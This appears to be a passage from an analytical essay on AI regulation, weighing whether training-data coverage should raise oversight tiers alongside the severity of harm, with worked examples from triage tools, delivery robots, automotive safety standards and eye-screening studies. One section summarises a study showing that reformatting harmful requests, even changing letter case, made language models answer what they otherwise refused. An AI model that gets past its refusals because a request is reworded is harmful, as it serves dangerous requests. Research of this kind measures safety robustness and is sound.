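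An advantage of liability is that nobody needs to agree in advance on how to measure a gap. But it depends on someone noticing the harm and proving its cause. A patient with a missed pneumonia may eventually learn of the mistake, whereas a rejected job applicant will probably never know that the software had seen few people like them. So liability complements review before sale but cannot replace it, especially where errors are hard to see.

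*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tests a method that makes a language model withhold its less reliable answers to keep errors below a set target. When the data drifted over time, a version with fixed settings missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations, while one that kept adjusting missed it in only 1. On a different dataset, without recalibration, both versions missed the target in 14 of 16 runs, and in the few that met it they withheld almost every answer. These results suggest that a maker may be able to handle gradual drift through monitoring, but that a move to a new setting should reopen the review and require new evidence, though neither change requires a different tier.

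### Severity depends on the domain

The plant-identification app shows why coverage cannot replace the domain in setting the tier. Its training data may have huge gaps, but most of its mistakes do little harm. Tiers based only on coverage could put the app under stricter oversight than a well-trained system that decides who gets a kidney transplant.

This objection rules out using coverage alone, but not considering it alongside the seriousness of the consequences, as Mukundan and colleagues recommend. They distinguish how well the evidence supports a system's output from how serious the consequences of relying on it would be, and propose more intensive review as either the evidence becomes harder to establish or the consequences become more serious. They also warn against averaging different aspects of the evidence into a single score, because strength in one could hide a serious weakness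 in another.

Simply multiplying probability by severity has a similar flaw, because a one-in-a-million chance of a harm rated 1,000,000 gets the same score as a certain harm rated 1. Most people would want a regulator to treat these differently, and the AI Act does so by banning some practices regardless of how likely they are to cause harm.

Severity is hardly objective, though. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) criticises the Act's tiers for resting on subjective judgements about how much harm is acceptable and to whom. It also argues that multiplying probability by impact is a poor way to handle the uncertainty of using AI in different contexts. Adding coverage would make some of that uncertainty visible, but it would not settle what harm is acceptable.

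### Is the gap measurable enough for a legal threshold?

A company that faces expensive duties above a threshold needs to be able to calculate which side it is on. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists six features that make training compute useful for regulating general-purpose models. Coverage does worse on most of them:

| Feature | Training compute | Training coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Roughly, through capability | Roughly, through the chance of error |
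| Easy to measure | A single number | Depends on the features and the reference sample |
| Hard to circumvent | Cutting compute usually weakens the model | Redefining the features can shrink the gap and leave the model unchanged |
| Known in advance | Developers can estimate it before training | Developers can plan the data but must guess the conditions of use |
| Outsiders can verify it | Compute suppliers can help | Requires access to the training data |
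| Tracks the developer's resources | Richer developers use more | Poorer developers may have larger gaps |

The last row matters because a compute threshold mostly spares small companies, while a coverage threshold could burden them most. A start-up with data from two hospitals will usually have a larger coverage gap than a big firm with data from two hundred. Stricter oversight of the start-up may be fair to patients, but it would also protect the big firm from competition.

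*Training Compute Thresholds* describes even compute as a very crude proxy for risk and recommends it only as a first filter. Cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements. By that standard, a coverage score could reasonably trigger a local test but not a full premarket review.

Defenders of coverage can reply that a regulator could measure the loss of accuracy directly and avoid distances altogether. *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025) proposes including this in a measure of the governance burden that training data are likely to create:

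*R* = max |*M*(validation) − *M*(shift)|

*M* is the model's performance, and the maximum is over a chosen set of shifts. If a model scores 90% in ordinary validation, 88% on next year's patients and 71% at a new hospital, *R* is 19 points. *R* is much easier to interpret than a distance, although it would also count a 19-point improvement as instability. Calculating it requires correct answers from every setting, and it covers only the shifts that someone chose to test. The objection therefore rules out a general numerical threshold for coverage, but not thresholds based on measured performance in named conditions.

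### What counts as being inside the data?

Some researchers question whether "inside the training data" means anything for modern models. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use the usual geometric definition, in which a model interpolates when a new point lies in the convex hull of the training points and extrapolates otherwise. They show that with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never lie inside the hull.

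The reason is that a point needs to be extreme in only one respect to fall outside. Suppose 1% of new patients fall outside the recorded range on each of 100 unrelated measurements. About 63% of patients will then be outside on at least one of them, and so outside the hull. Many more will be outside because of unusual combinations. For points spread evenly through a ball with *d* dimensions, a theorem that Balestriero and colleagues cite puts the number of training examples needed to enclose a new point at roughly:

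*N* = 2^(*d*/2) / *d*

With 100 dimensions, this is about 11 trillion examples. Even a tiny picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and each pixel is a dimension.

Using a network's internal features did not solve the problem. The researchers took features from a network trained on ImageNet and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 10 features, 90% did, but with 30, only 1% did. These were ordinary test images, not images from a new hospital or camera. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that, under this hull-based definition, models of high-dimensional data must extrapolate even when there is no distribution shift.

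A regulator that adopted the hull as a legal boundary would therefore flag nearly every input, including those the model handles well. The problem is worse for small datasets. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull useless when there are more dimensions than training examples, which could happen, for example, with a model trained on 200 patients with 300 measurements each.

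Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolation in this sense is a poor guide to performance, and they call for better geometric definitions. Distance from the training data may still matter. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, studied networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Their last hidden layer had 128 neurons, but a second network could compress that layer's activity into 8 numbers, and sometimes 4, without hurting accuracy. In this smaller space, most test images did lie inside the hull.

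That result is open to doubt, because compression can move points inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had shown this with the corners of a many-dimensional cube. Every corner is outside the hull of the others, but standard methods for drawing the cube in two dimensions put many of them inside. Bonnasse-Gahot also found, more usefully for regulators, that images closer to a training example were more likely to get the right label, both in the original 128 dimensions and after compression. That distance predicted errors much more reliably than whether an image was inside the hull.

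The study tested simple networks on familiar kinds of image, so it does not show how well distance works at a new hospital. But it suggests that a rule should treat coverage as a matter of degree. A yes-or-no boundary can still make sense for a chemical model with two descriptors or a bank model with a few variables. For images and text, "inside the data" is too vague for a law unless the law also specifies which features to use and how close is close enough.

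### Secret data and unknown tiers

Secret training data is a manageable problem when a company makes its own narrow product, because a regulator can demand the data in confidence. The problem is much harder when a company builds on someone else's general-purpose model, because that company cannot calculate the gap itself. A rule that treated undisclosed data as missing would push nearly every such product into the stricter tier, which would make the tier of little use for setting priorities.

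The secrecy of training data is a good reason to base rules on test coverage instead. A company can compare its own tests with its declared conditions of use without seeing the training data. It may not learn why the model fails on a certain group, but it can at least show whether anyone has tested the model on that group.

Basing tiers on coverage would also make it harder for companies to know their tier in advance, and that predictability is a main attraction of the EU's fixed lists. The same X-ray software might be in one tier at a hospital whose machines resemble those in its training data and in another at a hospital whose machines don't. If the tier depended on the patients a hospital actually treated, it could change after the hospital had signed a contract.

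The EU's lists leave some uncertainty too, but they have been getting clearer. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) examined AI systems under the draft Act and could not determine whether 40% of them were high-risk or not. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business Safe Bets* later assessed the products of 628 German start-ups under the final Act and reached no conclusion for 69 (11%). The samples differ, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Guidance can settle how an unclear domain is classified for every company at once, whereas coverage has to be measured separately for each new product.

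This is one of the stronger objections to using coverage to set the initial tier. It is weaker if the tier depends on the conditions a maker declares during design, because the maker then knows what data to collect. It is a weak objection to re-review, provided the law defines the triggers beforehand.

### Who would wait longer for useful systems?

Stricter review for poorly represented groups could leave them waiting while everyone else gets a useful product. Suppose nurses at a remote clinic detect 60 of every 100 melanomas. A new tool detects 90 in patients who are well represented in its training data and 70 in patients who are not. Delaying the tool for the second group would leave 10 more of every 100 melanomas undetected in the meantime. If those patients instead had access to specialists who detect 85, replacing the specialists with the tool would leave 15 more undetected.

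The effect of delay therefore depends on what people would use instead. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to compare AI with the practical alternatives and to examine human procedures just as critically. A coverage tier would not include this comparison, since it is based on how the model's use relates to its training data, not on how the model compares with the nurse.

Makers might also respond by excluding a group instead of collecting data about it. Kretschmer and colleagues recognise that collecting data again can cost more than the private benefit, and that some languages are rare in training text. A company might earn too little from speakers of a rare language to justify a new dataset, even if those speakers would benefit greatly. If the law let the company write "not for use in this language" on the label, it could comply while offering those speakers nothing. Their exclusion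 would then keep them out of future data as well.

Defenders of stricter review can answer that early access to a bad system does not help people in poorly covered groups, because they would experience more of its errors, and an app that wrongly reassures a patient can be worse than no app. This argument is persuasive when failures are hard to notice or reverse, but if they are easy to correct, a regulator can often reduce the harm without withholding the product. For example, NICE requires extra human review when DERM is used on darker skin, though this takes staff time and patients could end up waiting for it.

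Mukundan and colleagues would also let regulators authorise controlled trials separately, with safeguards, before anyone relies on a disputed output. Trials could supply the missing data, and public money could pay for them where companies would not. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act should help a little because, as Orrick explains, it extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The access objection is therefore strong against a tier that only delays sale, but weaker against extra checks during use. Nobody knows how long the delays would be, so a regulator that introduced such a tier should track them by group.

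### Does unpredictability favour tiers based on domain?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from supporters of coverage. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, they argue that regulators should stop relying on benchmark results and set tiers by application domain, because nobody can predict how AI models generalise.

Their experiment used AIR-Bench, a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests that a safe model should refuse, drawn up from regulations and company policies. The researchers picked 160 requests, 10 from each of 16 categories, and wrote each in 20 ways that changed the formatting or instructions but kept the harmful content. They gave every version to 11 language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which produced 35,200 responses. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each response was a proper refusal.

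For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points depending on the wording. For Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20 points, equivalent to 32 of the 160 requests. Some models refused a request in one format and answered it in another, sometimes when the only change was from lower to upper case.

For the median model, only 11 of the 45 pairs of wordings differed significantly, so most changes of wording had no detectable effect. The models were fairly small, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the exact ranges are a poor guide to current systems. But the result is still a problem for anyone who wants to certify a model from one run of a benchmark.

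Stanovsky and colleagues contrast AI testing with crash tests. If a car protects its passengers at 100 km/h, engineers can expect it to protect them at lower speeds, because they understand the physics. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting how a system will handle one prompt from how it handled another. The paper therefore proposes two tiers of oversight. High-risk applications, such as diagnosis, driving and legal decisions, would need a human in the loop and audits of real outputs. Lower-risk applications, such as summaries and image generation, would need warnings and disclaimers.

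Part of this follows, because regulators who cannot estimate how often a system will fail can still judge how bad a failure would be, and the domain is a reasonable guide to that. The experiment gives another reason not to lower a system's tier for good coverage. Almost any ODD would treat the upper-case and lower-case versions of a request as the same condition, so a model could appear to have complete test coverage and still fail on half of the cases it was supposed to cover.

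Coverage still matters, because models often do worse in new settings, even if their failure rates there can't be predicted. The crash-test comparison supports stricter treatment of untested conditions. If engineers had no theory connecting one speed with another, it would be sensible to approve a car only for speeds close to those they had tested. Mukundan and colleagues similarly propose permitting only the bounded use of AI that the evidence supports. The language models that missed their error targets in 14 of 16 runs on a new dataset illustrate the reason for such limits.

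A pure domain rule can also set the tier too low or too high. Stanovsky and colleagues put summarisation tools in the lower tier, but a hospital may use one to summarise patients' records. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of 100 emergency visits in which GPT-4, now an old model, made things up in 42% of its summaries and left out clinically relevant information in 47%, although the average potential harm was low. Under a domain rule, the hospital tool's tier would depend on whether a regulator classed its domain as "summarisation" or "healthcare".

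At the other extreme, Stanovsky and colleagues consider fully autonomous AI unsafe for any high-risk application, which would rule out driverless taxis everywhere. A regulator that considered the conditions in which a system had been tested could allow a taxi on streets where it had a good record and ban it from driving in snow. The regulator would still need to test many variations of each condition and look at the worst results as well as the average. For a chatbot, testing every request in 20 wordings means 3,200 responses per model instead of 160, which is a small cost for a company that wants to sell the chatbot to hospitals.

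## How could coverage be combined with severity in practice?

The car industry already combines severity with other factors. Its standard for faults in electronics and software, ISO 26262, uses three ratings to assign each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management (QM). None of the ratings measures coverage, but the way the standard combines them shows where coverage could fit.

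### Severity, exposure and controllability

Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a report for the US road safety agency, reproduce the three scales:

| Rating | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly a crash would hurt people | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal, or survival uncertain) |
| Exposure | How likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous | E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability) |
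| Controllability | Whether the driver or others could react in time to avoid harm | C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) |

If no rating is zero, the standard's lookup table gives the same result as adding the three ratings. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A steering fault at motorway speed might be rated S3, E4 and C3, which makes it level D. If drivers could easily correct it (C1), it would be level B.

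Exposure ratings tend to fall where training data are thin, so they work against an adjustment for coverage even though they seem the natural place for one. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis by language models, includes a simple rule that lowers exposure by one step in bad weather or poor visibility, because those conditions are less common. Training data are often thin in the same conditions. The rule is crude, and it predicted exposure worse than all 18 language-model set-ups in the benchmark, but lowering exposure for less common conditions follows from the standard's definition of exposure.

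Suppose 1% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, and few of its camera software's training images showed fog. The software misses 1 pedestrian in a million in clear weather and 1 in 1,000 in fog. In 100 million encounters, it would miss 99 pedestrians in clear weather and 1,000 in fog. The exposure rating accounts for how rare fog is, but not for the software's higher failure rate in it, and neither does any other rating.

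Carmakers avoid part of this problem by giving a hazard the strictest level it reaches in any situation, so a hazard that also arises in clear weather keeps its high level. This does not help with systems built only for rare situations. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) analysed a system that makes emergency manoeuvres. Some of its hazardous scenarios were rated A or QM only because they were rare, and the researchers concluded that they could not rely on ASILs to determine the system's safety goals.

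Another obstacle is that ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers hazards from malfunctions but excludes a system's normal performance. Software that misses a pedestrian because its training data contained nobody similar may be working as built. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortcomings. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a perception module rated QM can therefore still cause a dangerous situation without any hardware fault. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems in road vehicles.

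Controllability is a better precedent for handling missing evidence. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance on rating it for Level 4 and 5 vehicles, which may have no steering wheel, so they assumed the worst rating, C3. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes adding evidence on transferability and predictability to the controllability rating. Under that proposal, worse evidence could never lower an ASIL, and a hazard that injures nobody would stay at QM however poor the evidence. Both rules would also suit coverage.

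### How the AI is used and how far anyone can assure it

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety-related systems, combines different factors. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. Its example scheme assigns a usage level according to how the AI could affect safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
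| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make decisions automatically |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the system, with or without automated decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Kept separate, so that it cannot affect the safety function |

The scheme then assigns a technology class. Developers can assure Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing, and Class III has no known adequate methods. A neural network that decides when a warehouse robot must stop would be at level A1 and probably in Class II. If engineers moved that decision to a simple distance sensor and isolated the network from it, the network would be at level D, where existing safety methods are enough for any class.

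A product's data would rarely change either rating, because the technology class depends on whether suitable methods exist, not on how well the product's maker has applied them. The report lists the complexity of the environment as highly relevant to the classification but gives no rule for how it should change a system's class.

Coverage appears instead in the report's advice on testing. The test data should include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis, the reasonable variations of each, and enough diverse examples. Developers may include rare events that would do great harm in proportion to their risk rather than their actual frequency. For the car in the example, that would mean including fog in far more than 1% of the test data. The report sets no requirements, and its planned successor is still a draft. Comments on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety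 and AI systems — Part 3* closed in April 2026.

Other regulators also combine factors. The FDA combines model influence with decision consequence, and EASA uses a cap on critical functions, but neither agency grades the coverage of an individual product.

### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below shows how severity could set a minimum tier that coverage can raise but not lower. No regulator uses this scheme, and its thresholds are arbitrary.

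| Worst plausible harm | Minimum tier | Oversight at that tier |
|---|---|---|
| Slight and easily undone | 1 | The maker keeps records and answers complaints |
| Lost money or opportunities, or minor injury | 2 | The maker also tests the system and monitors it in use |
| Death, lasting injury or a comparable loss | 3 | An independent body also checks the tests before first use |
| No harm starts here | 4 | The independent body also approves each new setting, beginning with a supervised trial |

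A system moves up one tier if its coverage gap is too large or its environment is open. If both are true, it still moves up only one tier, because an open environment often causes the gap. Systems that can do only slight harm stay in tier 1, just as hazards that injure nobody stay at QM.

The gap in test coverage is the share of cases in the new setting that belong to subgroups with fewer than 60 test cases. People can check it without seeing secret training data. If a system made no errors on 60 cases from a subgroup, its true error rate there would probably be below 5%. The gap is too large above 20% for systems that start in tier 2, and above 5% for systems that start in tier 3, where mistakes are worse.

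Suppose a streaming service tests its music recommender on German listeners and then launches it in Indonesia, where 70% of listening falls into subgroups with too few test cases. A bad recommendation wastes only a few seconds of the listener's time, so the system stays in tier 1 despite the large coverage gap. If the regulator also counted the income of local musicians whom the recommender overlooks, the minimum would be tier 2 and the gap would raise the system to tier 3. The judgement about severity therefore matters more here than the coverage measurement.

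**A triage tool at a new hospital.** The tool decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. A wrong decision can kill, so the tool starts in tier 3. The new hospital checks 400 recent patients and finds that 72 of them (18%) belong to subgroups with too few test cases, mostly very old people who arrived by ambulance, so the tool moves to tier 4 for a trial. During the trial, nurses sort patients as usual while the tool runs in the background. Once there are enough cases from those subgroups and the tool has done well on them, it can return to tier 3, but even excellent data would never move it to tier 2.

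A delivery robot that moves slowly along marked lanes in a warehouse, among trained staff, might bruise someone, so it is in tier 2. If it is moved to a street, it could knock over a frail pedestrian or make a cyclist swerve into traffic, which raises the minimum to tier 3. The street is also open, meaning that the robot can meet situations nobody has listed, and this raises it to tier 4. To avoid counting the same fact twice, assessors would need to count the cyclists only toward severity and the unlisted situations only toward openness.

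| System | Domain alone, before and after the move | Combined scheme, before and after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Music recommender | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Triage tool | 3 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
| Delivery robot | 2 and 2 | 2 and 4 |

The comparison assumes that all goods delivery falls under one domain. Lawmakers could make street delivery a separate domain with a higher tier, which would account for most of the change in the robot's use without any measurement. They could not do the same for the triage tool, because both hospitals use it for the same purpose and no one could tell the patients' ages from the new hospital's name.

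The thresholds would determine how much work the scheme creates. If half of 200 hospitals had gaps above 5%, the independent body would have to approve 100 settings for one product. Before adopting a threshold, a regulator could apply it to past deployments and check whether those it flags had more errors than the rest.

### Who would measure the gap?

The maker and the hospital could calculate the gap without exchanging medical records. The regulator would choose the subgroups for all triage tools, which would leave makers less room to game the measure. The maker would publish how many test cases it has in each subgroup, and the hospital would count its own patients by the same subgroups. The independent body could repeat the count on a sample.

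The hospital should count consecutive patients, or a random sample from a whole year, so that the count includes winter as well as quieter months. It should also include patients with incomplete records, because the tool may handle them worst. With 400 patients, the 18% figure is accurate to within about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to compare with a 5% threshold.

The robot's operator has no list of past cases to sample, but could drive the robot along the planned streets under human control and record the conditions it encounters. If new combinations of conditions still appear often after several weeks, the recordings are a poor reference and the operator should treat the environment as open.

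The hospital could repeat its count every three months, and immediately after a known change such as the closure of a nearby emergency department.

Counting patients cannot detect concept shift, so someone also has to check the tool's answers. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes an independent evaluation of 20,258 eye-screening episodes in England, which found that software could cost-effectively replace the first human reader. In that arrangement, people check every positive result and a random 10% of the negative ones. The random checks are the main way to find disease the software has missed.

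Random checks can be slow to reveal a problem. If a clinic has 1,000 negative results and 20 are wrong, a random 10% sample will contain about 2 of the mistakes on average, and has a 12% chance of containing none. Checking a larger share of results from poorly tested subgroups would find such problems sooner.

### What happens when the gap grows?

Suppose a hospital's gap rises from 3% to 7% when a nearby children's hospital closes and its patients start to arrive. The hospital can respond the same day by having nurses sort the children without the tool. The tool's cases then look much as they did before, so its gap falls back to about 3% and its tier can stay the same. If the hospital wants to use the tool on children, it moves to tier 4 and begins a trial.

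A limit on use can therefore work faster than a new tier, and it affects only the patients who are poorly covered by the training data. But it also deprives children of any benefit from the tool, so the regulator might set a deadline for the maker to test the tool on children or explain why it will not.

If the gap hovers around 5%, the tool could move back and forth between tiers. To prevent this, the rule could require two successive counts above 5% before the tier rises, and two below 3% before it falls. Publishing the rule in advance would help makers and hospitals agree in their contracts on who pays for new tests. A street robot needs a quicker response. If it has never been tested in snow, its operator should stop using it when snow falls, without waiting for a second count.

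### The cost of stopping individual cases

A system can also check each input as it arrives. TR 5469 describes a design in which a monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs and hands control to a simpler back-up when it finds one. For the triage tool, a nurse could take over.

The difficulty is that unfamiliar inputs are usually rare, so even a good detector mostly flags familiar ones. Suppose 1% of inputs are out-of-distribution, and the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of 10,000 patients, 100 are unfamiliar and it flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar patients. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are right. In general:

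share of alarms that are right = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Here *π* is the share of inputs that are out-of-distribution, *s* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags. If a nurse needs three minutes for each alarm, the false alarms take about 25 hours. *f* would have to fall below 1% for half the alarms to be correct.

Some correct alarms are also unnecessary. If the tool would have been right for 60% of the unfamiliar patients anyway, only 38 of the 95 correct alarms prevent a mistake. Assuming a 95% detection rate is optimistic, because the detectors Li and colleagues tested on photographs missed more than 60% of unfamiliar inputs on average.

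The same detector is much more useful just after a move to a new hospital. If 20% of patients there are unfamiliar, 83% of the detector's alarms are correct. The total number of alarms can also help show when a gap is growing. The detector flags about 5.0% of cases when no patients are unfamiliar and 5.9% when 1% are. That rise would be distinguishable from chance over 10,000 patients but not over 500. This works only if the detector's error rates stay the same in the new conditions, which the hospital would have to check.

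A field study in Thailand shows how such a gate can burden patients. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system that screens for diabetic eye disease. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

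Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or who could not easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes believed that a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and they spent time trying to retake or edit images. The gate checked image quality rather than distance from the training data, but an out-of-distribution detector would create the same work.

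The researchers reduced the harm by having eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This avoided some unnecessary journeys without making the system accept images it could not read, but it took more of the specialists' time.

In a larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested a deep-learning system on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked every image as a safeguard. It referred 31.5% of patients because of eye disease, poor vision or an image it could not grade. A health service that refers patients with ungradable images needs enough specialists to see them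 as well as the patients with disease.
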